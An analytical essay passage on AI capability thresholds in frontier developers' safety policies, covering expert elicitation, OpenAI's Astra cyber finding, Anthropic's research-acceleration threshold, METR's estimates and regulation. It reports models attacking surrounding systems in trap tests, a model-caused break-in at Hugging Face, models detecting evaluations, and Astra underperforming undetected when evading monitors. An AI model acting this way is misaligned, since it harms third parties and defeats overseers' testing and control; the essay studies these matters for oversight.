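### Asking about more than two levels

Williams and colleagues' two figures, 0.3 and 1.5 percent, fit a jump and a steady increase equally well, so they don't show that matching the virologists is a threshold. A trial of a single model has the same limitation because it also gives only two points.

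The lower figure is an overall forecast that already allows for some chance that AI gains the capability, so it doesn't estimate the risk without it. An expert who put that chance at 10 percent would have to believe that the risk without the capability was about 0.17 percent.

Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine that a repeat of the trial found that 5, 25 or 50 percent of people with AI completed the central tasks. The median estimates of the risk of an outbreak were 0.3, 0.7 and 1.3 percent, which is almost a straight line. This is evidence that the forecasters did not expect a large break, but three points could easily miss a smaller one.

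In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) showed cybersecurity experts five hacking exercises of increasing difficulty. For each exercise, they asked how likely a criminal group would be to succeed with malware if that exercise were the hardest its AI could solve. From a baseline of 25 percent without AI, the estimates rose to 30–35 percent for the models of the time and 40–65 percent for models that could solve the hardest exercises.

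Several experts said that the last two exercises were on another level of complexity, which is the closest any of these studies came to finding a break. The evidence is thin because only seven people answered every question, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood what was asked. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the exercises came in order of difficulty.

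The experts worked in two separate panels, which turned out to be the most useful part of the design. One panel thought that an AI able to solve hard exercises would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought the exercises were too tidy to reveal much about real attacks, and gave lower estimates. Averaging the two panels' estimates would have hidden this disagreement, which an uplift trial could help to settle. Within a panel, discussion brought estimates closer together. On the fourth exercise, for example, one expert moved from 40 to 55 percent after two colleagues had given 55 and 60.

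Researchers have to ask the same experts about several levels, preferably in random order and without telling them which levels are still to come. Asking each expert about only one level would avoid the bias from ordering, but opinions vary too much for that. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. If such opinions follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, researchers would need about 500 experts per level to detect a doubling of the risk.

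How researchers combine the answers can also hide or exaggerate a break. Suppose five experts each believe that the risk jumps from 0.3 to 1.3 percent, but place the jump at success rates of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent. Their average rises in five small steps and looks like a slope. If researchers report the median instead, it jumps at 30 percent, and the experts seem to agree on that threshold even though four of the five place the jump elsewhere. To show whether experts believe in a break, researchers have to publish each person's curve.

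### Questions with known answers

Forecasts of rare catastrophes are very hard to score. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey in which experts estimated a 50 percent chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. A single outcome could not have shown whether that estimate was right.

The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a partial solution. Researchers also ask the experts seed questions from the same field, to which only the researchers know the answers. Each expert gives a range for every answer. Experts score well if their ranges are narrow and contain the truth as often as they should. Cooke's method gives high scorers more weight on the questions that nobody can check, and can ignore low scorers altogether. Even a dozen seed questions are informative, because an expert whose 90 percent ranges contain the truth 90 percent of the time has only about a 3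 percent chance of missing four or more of 12 answers.

Parry and colleagues similarly ranked their forecasters on 12 questions about the laboratory trial. The best 15 forecasters, none of them virologists, put the risk of an outbreak at 0.18 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for the whole panel. After learning the results, these 15 lowered their estimate to 0.10 percent. However, all 12 questions concerned one trial in which novices did badly, so anyone pessimistic about novices would have scored well on most of them.

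Those questions also tested knowledge of laboratory skill, but the largest uncertainties are how many people want to attack and how much harm they would do. A better seed question for these uncertainties might be how many people a given country's courts convicted of trying to make ricin, a poison, in a given decade. Someone who answers such questions well could still be wrong about how AI will change attackers' behaviour, but would deserve more trust than someone who answers them badly.

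### Agreement among companies

In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described an emerging consensus on biological weapons among its members Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six had a threshold for models that significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use such weapons. But the Forum acknowledged that nobody had defined "significant", so the firms had not agreed on how much help would cross the threshold. They also differed in how they grouped potential users by skill. OpenAI and Microsoft both rated meaningful help with known threats as High if it went to people with some technical background, but Microsoft added a Critical level for help to "low-skilled" people.

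That agreement helps companies coordinate. Companies with similar thresholds can share tests and compare results, and each has less reason to fear that a rival is using a looser definition.

The six firms probably did not settle on novice uplift separately, so their agreement is weaker evidence that it is the right thing to measure. The Frontier Model Forum based its account on discussions among its members and outside experts, and pointed to a few earlier papers with similar arguments. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes threat modelling as work shared among developers, independent researchers and subject experts, with developers commissioning outside studies and drawing on independent researchers' findings. Later policies could also have borrowed from earlier ones.

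If the errors of six advisers have a correlation of 0.5, their average is only as reliable as that of 1.7 independent advisers. Adding more advisers whose errors are equally correlated could never raise that figure above two. Nobody has measured how correlated AI companies' errors are, but six similar policies clearly count for much less than six independent findings. If a group that started from different material, such as historians of past weapons programmes, reached the same conclusion, it would add more support than a seventh company would.

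A broader survey found that experts agreed on general principles but not on how to apply them. Schuett, Choi and colleagues, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and other institutions, invited 379 experts to respond to 98 statements for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), and 166 took part. Participants generally agreed that thresholds need a justification, but not on what it should be. For capability thresholds, the options included threat models, uplift trials and risk thresholds.

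The survey did not ask directly whether thresholds were a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues admit that this omission may have suggested they were. The survey also took some of its definitions from Koessler and colleagues' paper, which Schuett co-wrote. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the survey's framing.

### Why judgement is unavoidable

The Frontier Model Forum defends the use of expert judgement on the grounds that AI developers have little else to rely on. Nuclear engineers can often estimate risks from records of component failures, but no such records exist for catastrophes caused by AI. Nuclear regulators also consult experts when data are scarce.

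Historical records only loosely limit estimates of risk. If 50 years had passed without anyone starting an epidemic in the way Righetti describes, the yearly chance of one could still be as high as 6 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, which is 40 times Righetti's baseline. Cyberattacks are common enough to count, but Jackson and colleagues warn that records of attacks made without AI will become scarce as attackers adopt it. It will then be harder to tell how much AI has added.

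None of this makes the experts' numbers reliable. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their own exact figures. The EU's code of practice asks developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what that means. The argument for publishing numbers anyway is that other people can see where they disagree. If a company predicts that damage from cyberattacks will rise tenfold and it stays flat, the company's model was wrong, whereas a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase the damage is much harder to refute.

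A developer that sets a capability threshold implicitly assumes how many people would attack, even if it declines to estimate the number. In the invented example, suppose a company wants AI to add no more than $500 million a year in damage and sets its threshold at a 2 percent success rate. Given the other estimates, it has assumed that about ten groups would attack.

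## What models have been observed to do, and whether progress has changed pace

Developers can observe what a model does, although nobody can observe how many groups would use AI to attack. In 2026, OpenAI found that Astra could do what the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks describes. That same year, Anthropic had to judge whether its own research was speeding up enough to cross its threshold for automated AI research.

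### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Hardened systems have extra defences against intrusion.

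OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out this level, a conclusion it had reached the night before. At the time of the announcement, it had a few days of preliminary results and expert opinions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on its own model over cyber risk.

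By 1 September OpenAI had much better evidence, which it set out in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit publicly known flaws. OpenAI worried about contamination, but the score would have been weak evidence anyway, because the first part of the threshold concerns flaws nobody knows about yet.

OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. All 20 had become public only between June and August. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and wrote far less text. But 20 flaws in one program are a small sample. If a model exploited 15 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate would run from 51 to 91 percent, and the result would be weak evidence about other software. During the test, Astra also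 found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack, which is more informative than its success rate.

In the last and strongest piece of evidence, experts tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. Contamination is unlikely to explain this, because training data can't contain a flaw that nobody has published. Outsiders can also check such a result more easily than a benchmark score, since the software's maintainers can confirm whether a reported flaw is real. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold.

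OpenAI took most of the burdensome measures before that conclusion, on suspicion alone. It paused some internal work, isolated Astra's testing environments, strengthened protection against theft of the model and began monitoring every use of it with tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring required roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

Confirmation mostly affected customers. OpenAI planned to open Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first, and it extended its monitoring to outside use. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful requests and Sol refused 59 percent. On 28 August, four days before it announced the finding, OpenAI restarted the large training run it had been holding back. It released Astra two days after the announcement. OpenAI applies the internal safeguards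 to "Astra models" as a family, so they appear to cover later versions without a new finding for each.

Acting on suspicion is sensible because the developer doesn't need to know exactly when a model crosses the threshold. But it means the formal finding triggers little. OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical in the same post in which it judged the safeguards good enough for release, so by then the finding required almost nothing more of the company. A finding that would have added months of delay would be a harder test of the policy.

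### What a demonstration settles

OpenAI's biology tests require inferring practical ability from written answers. The cyber evidence requires much less inference, because Astra did what the threshold describes.

The wording is still open to interpretation. OpenAI mentioned a browser engine, a browser and an operating system, which is not obviously "many". Browsers are widely used, but some readers would reserve "critical" for the software that runs power stations and hospitals. In its own summary, OpenAI says that Astra can work "without a person guiding each step", which is a weaker condition than the framework's "without human intervention". A company that wanted to rate Astra High could have argued from any of these points. To its credit, OpenAI took the broader reading, but another developer with the same results might not.

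A successful demonstration also shows more than a failed one, because a model that fails might have succeeded if testers had paid for more attempts. Suppose an earlier model had a 2 percent chance of building such an attack each time it tried. Testers would have about an even chance of seeing a success in 35 attempts, and a 95 percent chance in 150. Whether a model is found to have an ability therefore depends partly on the testing budget. Astra uses less text, which makes each attempt cheaper, so some of the gap between Astra and Sol may be a difference in cost. The September finding shows that the ability existed by then, but it may have appeared earlier.

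A demonstration also does not show that risk changes once a model has that ability. The break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had rated no other model Critical, so a model without that rating had already caused real harm.

OpenAI later built traps based on the incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. If those results hold up, Astra was less dangerous in this respect despite being the more capable model. This can happen because the harm a model does on its own initiative depends on its tendencies as well as its abilities, and a curve that plots risk against capability alone, like R(c), omits those tendencies.

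Astra's clean record should be treated with some caution. OpenAI noted in a 9 September addition to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026), in *Measuring alignment eval tells*, found that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish tests of their behaviour from tests of their abilities, often by noticing that a task looks like a trap. A model that recognises traps might behave well only when it sees one. OpenAI also found that Astra, when pushed to evade its monitors, could underperform on tests without being detected.

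### Attacks before and after

If risk rises sharply when models reach Critical ability, serious attacks should become more common once such models are in use. Checking for that increase is more realistic than waiting for an epidemic, but it may take more data than expected. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling, researchers need about 23 attacks in the period before the change and about 46 in an equally long period after it, assuming attacks occur independently and at a steady rate within each period. To have the same chance of detecting a 25 percent increase, they need about 280 attacks in the first period.

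Only about two months separated the system cards for GPT-5.6 and Astra. To compare attacks in the two months before one model with the two months after it, researchers would need a baseline of about 140 serious attacks a year, and victims would have to report them promptly.

Even a good count would be hard to interpret, because OpenAI restricts Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. Defenders also have the same models, or better access to them, and may be fixing flaws faster than attackers can use them.

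Records of discoveries are easier to obtain than records of attacks. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (Cunningham and Rush, 2026) examined public records in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had sped up discovery. In cybersecurity, a sharp rise in known flaws could accompany either more attacks or fewer, because each flaw that a defender finds first is one fewer for attackers.

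### What doubling the rate of progress means

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is partly a test for a break in a trend, so it is the closest AI equivalent to the economists' debt thresholds. The threshold covers AI that could fully automate, or "dramatically accelerate", the work of large teams of leading researchers in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests models only on AI research. Current models are probably best suited to that field, and faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers.

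Models can cross the threshold through substitution, if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of what those employees cost. They can also cross it through acceleration, if the pace of progress doubles for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation and the trend looks likely to steepen further.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in an ordinary year, for a combined gain of 9 times. Two such years bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times, so a year at double the pace must do the same. If computing power still only triples that year, training methods must become 27 times as efficient, which would ordinarily take three years.

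Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough to double the pace of progress, as Anthropic points out. The company has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Kwa (2026) argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that, under standard economic assumptions, this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. But experiments also need computing power, and researchers who write code faster may spend longer waiting for that computing power.

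The new pace also has to be double the rate Anthropic would have expected or the fastest rate it has observed over at least three model generations without much help from AI, whichever is higher. Requiring three generations stops one unusually good release from setting the baseline, but the fastest of several short stretches is still partly the result of luck.

Suppose progress is really 15 points a year on some index, individual models typically land 3 points above or below the trend, and a new generation arrives every six months. A trend line through three models then has a standard error of about 4 points a year, and the fastest of five such stretches would average about 20 points a year. Anthropic would be looking for twice that estimate, or 40 points a year, when actual progress had already doubled at 30.

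The attribution rule requires a difficult judgement about causes, but the threshold would be much worse without it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. That was roughly when developers turned to reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused the speedup. A threshold that required only a doubling in the pace of progress could therefore have been met in 2024 for a reason unrelated to automated research.

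### How close Anthropic is to a factor of two

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited a survey of its own staff as part of its argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from automating research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

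By August the margin was much smaller. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public risk report with the version that METR read. In public, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

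For practical purposes, 1.97 and 2 are the same number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accordingly assesses the threshold separately from the danger. It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought they might well have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main result, which is that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the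 cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If that guess is right, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Under the standard that OpenAI applied to Astra in early August, Anthropic would have to act as though it had crossed the threshold, because the interval extends well above two. But Anthropic's policy counts the threshold as met only "if we determine" that it is, and Anthropic can't determine that from an interval that also extends well below two. The choice between these standards matters far more here than whether the threshold is two or, say, 1.8.

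The interval also leaves out much of the uncertainty. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Little of this appeared in the news. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, much as politicians had quoted the 90 percent debt figure without its caveats.

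In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong that was still active in late 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) offers another reading of the trend. On this reading, the pace of progress in OpenAI's models about doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, so Anthropic's speedup may reflect a later switch to reasoning models. This fits the timing well, and METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed to the change in late 2025. If this reading is right, Anthropic's current pace is about what OpenAI managed without much automation, and whether it counts as a doubling depends on which company's past progress is the baseline.

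In the other reading, from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), scores jumped when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. Only the steeper slope bears on Anthropic's worry about further acceleration, because it keeps adding to the lead after the single gain from the jump. METR rejected a jump as the whole explanation, but a jump with a milder change of slope fits the data quite well. Leaving out Anthropic's smaller Sonnet models makes this fit less persuasive, but there are too few models for the data to settle the matter.

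### Yardsticks that disagree

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gave the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, after the first stage of training and before any reinforcement learning. Researchers often express it as perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions of what comes next are as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options.

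OpenAI gave figures for 13 models, all scored on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fitted a line with one bend to the data, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year before the bend and 14 percent a year after it.

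Analysts have looked for a change of pace on several measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found none on an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks. Epoch's other article also covers METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that models can complete about half the time.

| Yardstick | Whose models | Break | Pace after, relative to before | Analysis |
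|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Best from any developer | April 2024 | 1.9 | Epoch AI |
| METR time horizon | Best from any developer | October 2024 | 1.4 | Epoch AI |
| WeirdML index | Several developers | None | 1 | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch index | Anthropic | October 2025 | 1.9 | METR |
| Pretraining loss | OpenAI | February 2026 | 7.1 | Cotra and colleagues |

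Some of the disagreement arises because loss does not account for reinforcement learning, which drove much of the progress after 2024. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, a reasoning model, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Epoch also suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks like those in WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools.

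The 2026 break is more puzzling. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note from December about why OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while two indices of capability did not. METR suggests, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. For now, a developer could find a break in 2026, or avoid finding one, by choosing which measure to use.

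The factor of seven is large mainly because loss had barely moved before. The two slopes add up to a fall of about 0.19 from late 2022 to November 2026. Spread evenly, that would be 0.047 a year, with no acceleration. This is close to the account gw (2026) gives in *gw's Shortform*, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and gained two years of ordinary research progress at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. The account also fits an observation by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that GPT-4.5 scored about the same as the much later GPT-5.5. OpenAI had therefore reached that level, with an unusually large model, well before the supposed break.

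Delayed progress probably doesn't fully explain the change in pace. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff sampled the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. The cause could therefore have been different by the end of the change than at its start.

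The measurement may also be unreliable. Mowshowitz says that OpenAI changed how it divides text into units between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have shifted the scores, and that its sample of unseen code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely.

Pachocki wants developers to set shared limits on loss and not pass them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned that a limit based on it would have drawbacks, such as giving developers a reason to push harder on reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover. A limit on loss would also have to correspond to some level of danger, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarks that nobody had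 predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

Benchmarks measure abilities that people care about, but they stop showing improvement once models score near the maximum. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. METR found that the benchmarks in Anthropic's index were increasingly saturated. Saturation can make a real acceleration look like a slowdown, and replacing the benchmarks makes it harder to compare the new pace with the old.

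### Why the alarm comes late

A break in the trend is hard to confirm with only a handful of models. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* pointed out that a line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one. A better fit therefore doesn't show that the trend changed unless the test includes the kind of correction that Hansen made for debt.

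If progress on the invented index doubles from 15 to 30 points a year and a new model arrives every three months, the first four models at the new pace would give a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.3 to 2.7 times the old pace. That is about as wide as METR's interval for Anthropic. Eight models would narrow the interval to between 1.8 and 2.2, but the eighth would arrive a year after the fourth. These figures assume that the company knows the old pace exactly and when the change happened, so the real uncertainty is larger.

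Four models take nine months, which at double speed is 18 months of ordinary progress. If the company then needs six months to build stronger safeguards, they will be ready 15 months after the pace changes. In the earlier example, risk doubled every six months. At twice the pace, it would double every three months and rise 32-fold over those 15 months.

Anthropic's wording covers a doubling that the company "observe[s] or expect[s]", so it can apply before the doubling shows up in the trend. To expect a doubling that early, the company needs evidence from earlier in the process, such as how much research AI is already doing.

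OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks the share of delegated tasks that the company's agents finished without help. According to The Rundown AI, that share rose between March and October 2026 from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. The results varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

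OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, which could greatly affect the overall success rate. Suppose agents always succeed at 60 percent of easy tasks and 10 percent of hard ones. If easy tasks went from 26 to 72 percent of the total, the overall success rate would rise from 23 to 46 percent without any improvement in the agents. Nothing suggests that the shift was that large, but OpenAI could settle the question by testing each new model on the same tasks.

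Success on delegated tasks is also weak evidence of the pace of research as a whole. Anthropic's figures are more informative because they weight tasks by the human working time involved. Anthropic estimates, partly from Claude's ratings, that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. If that work had stopped taking any human time and nothing else had changed, the same staff could have worked about 1.35 times as fast. Claude would have to lead half the work to double their speed this way. METR's estimate of 1.9 is well above 1.35, so if AI explains most of the acceleration, much of its contribution must come from helping with work that people still lead, or from experiments that nobody would otherwise have run.

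Anthropic says in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and call for lighter safeguards. The share of research that AI leads would be a reasonable basis for one. A threshold of, say, a quarter of the work would be a convention and not meant to mark a break, but the company could check it every month instead of waiting for several more generations of models. Claude had already crossed that threshold by August, according to Anthropic's figures.

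## Whether outsiders can check a threshold, and how thresholds are revised

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic decided the question that METR's interval had left open. In a filing for its stock market flotation, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company stated that it had met its threshold for automated AI research "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain.

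The two statements are compatible, because Anthropic's policy counts a doubling the company expects as well as one it has observed. But outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. METR has published an estimate of the pace so far, but nobody outside the company can test the models on which the expectation depends.

### What a replication would need

A student refuted the claim that growth collapses when public debt reaches 90 percent of GDP after getting the working spreadsheet behind it. To check a capability threshold in the same way, a researcher would need the five things in this table.

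| What a replicator needs | What it is for | What outsiders can get now |
|---|---|---|
| The threat model | Judging whether the ability would lead to the harm | An outline in each policy, seldom with numbers of attackers or chances of success |
| The test questions, or a trusted holder of them | Repeating the test | Some public tests. Sensitive biology questions stay private, but holders such as SecureBio run them on new models |
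| Raw scores | Recomputing the result and trying other cut-offs | Mostly averages, without the answers to each question |
| Elicitation settings, such as tools, number of attempts and treatment of refusals | Telling a weak model from a weak effort | Partial descriptions |
| The rule from scores to verdict | Reaching the same conclusion from the same scores | Usually a panel's overall judgement |

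The most serious gap is that OpenAI doesn't specify how many of its four biology cut-offs a model must cross to be rated High, so a second panel given Astra's scores could reach a different verdict without making a mistake.

In 2023, the British government proposed a good standard for whether outsiders can check a threshold. It recommended thresholds specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met them (Pistillo, 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*). A developer could test its thresholds against this standard at little expense by giving the same files on several models to reviewers who work separately, then comparing their verdicts. The files would have to include borderline models, because reviewers who call most models safe will often agree by chance. If two reviewers each call nine models in ten safe at random,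 they agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

Government institutes fill some of the gaps. The UK's AI Security Institute gives away its testing software, Inspect, and publishes some of its results. It keeps its most sensitive test questions private, and the public often sees its findings on an unreleased model only as a summary in the developer's system card.

Testing a finished model also comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

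### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests of model behaviour.

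NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he welcomes the programme and the choice of partners. He reports that, under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

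Those terms are tolerable for a pilot, mainly because readers will learn what the evaluators could not see. The bigger limitation for capability thresholds is that the first assessments cover alignment (whether models pursue the goals their developers intend) and whether monitoring would catch a model that doesn't. None of the announced work would redo the biology cut-offs or the finding that Astra is Critical for cyberattacks.

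Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims. This would work well for thresholds. For example, OpenAI's claim that Astra is below Critical in biology depends on four low scores, so evaluators could try to raise those scores with their own prompts and tools, within a fixed budget. If they failed, the claim would be more credible than OpenAI's own staff could make it by repeating the tests.

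Google DeepMind promises less. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a researcher at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the company says it may involve outsiders "as needed" but doesn't specify when, or what information they would receive. The commentary also finds that the company could better justify its chosen levels, and that the framework doesn't identify who can block a release.

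### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets more requirements for thresholds than the American laws do. Developers can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that their model hasn't reached. They must also build in a safety margin and justify how they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

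Most of this information goes to the EU's AI Office. The public is entitled only to summaries, and only where they help people assess or reduce a risk. For each relevant test, the developer gives the office at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and more on request. Five samples may reveal a badly broken test, but a fault affecting one answer in ten would appear in them only 41 percent of the time.

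Pistillo quotes an early draft of the code that called for tiers "on a fixed and comparable scale" across companies where possible. In the final version, each company defines its own tiers, so the office can check a developer against the developer's own tiers more easily than against a rival's.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers that have yearly revenue above $500 million and make the largest models to publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. After a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but must describe the kind of material it removed and keep the full text for five years. New York amended its RAISE Act, due to take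 effect in January 2027, to follow California's law closely.

California therefore requires a developer to justify a change to a threshold but not the original threshold, so a company that starts with a lax threshold and never changes it does not have to justify it.

The law may also apply to a different document from the scaling policy. The GovAI commentary notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate frameworks to meet their legal duties, while Google DeepMind appears to use its scaling policy to meet them. A company with two documents could loosen the more ambitious one without changing the one it relies on for compliance.

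### When the measured party keeps the books

Under all of these rules, developers still run most of the tests, choose the settings and report the scores. European governments were in a similar position under the 3 percent deficit limit, because each compiled its own accounts. The 1997 figures decided who could adopt the euro. That year, France accepted a one-off payment of 37.5 billion francs from France Télécom and in return took over future pension costs for the company's staff. The payment reduced the 1997 deficit by about half a percent of GDP, while the pension costs went into later budgets.

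In *What do deficits tell us about debt?* (2006), the economists Jürgen von Hagen and Guntram Wolff looked for signs of such manoeuvres across the 15 countries then in the EU. They started from an accounting identity:

change in debt = deficit + stock-flow adjustment.

If a government reports a deficit of 2.5 percent of GDP but its debt grows by 4 percent of GDP, the adjustment is 1.5 percent of GDP. Many adjustments are legitimate. A fall in the currency makes foreign debt more expensive, and a government that borrows to buy shares in a company adds to its debt without adding to its deficit. But legitimate adjustments should not tend to replace deficits just when a deficit limit takes effect.

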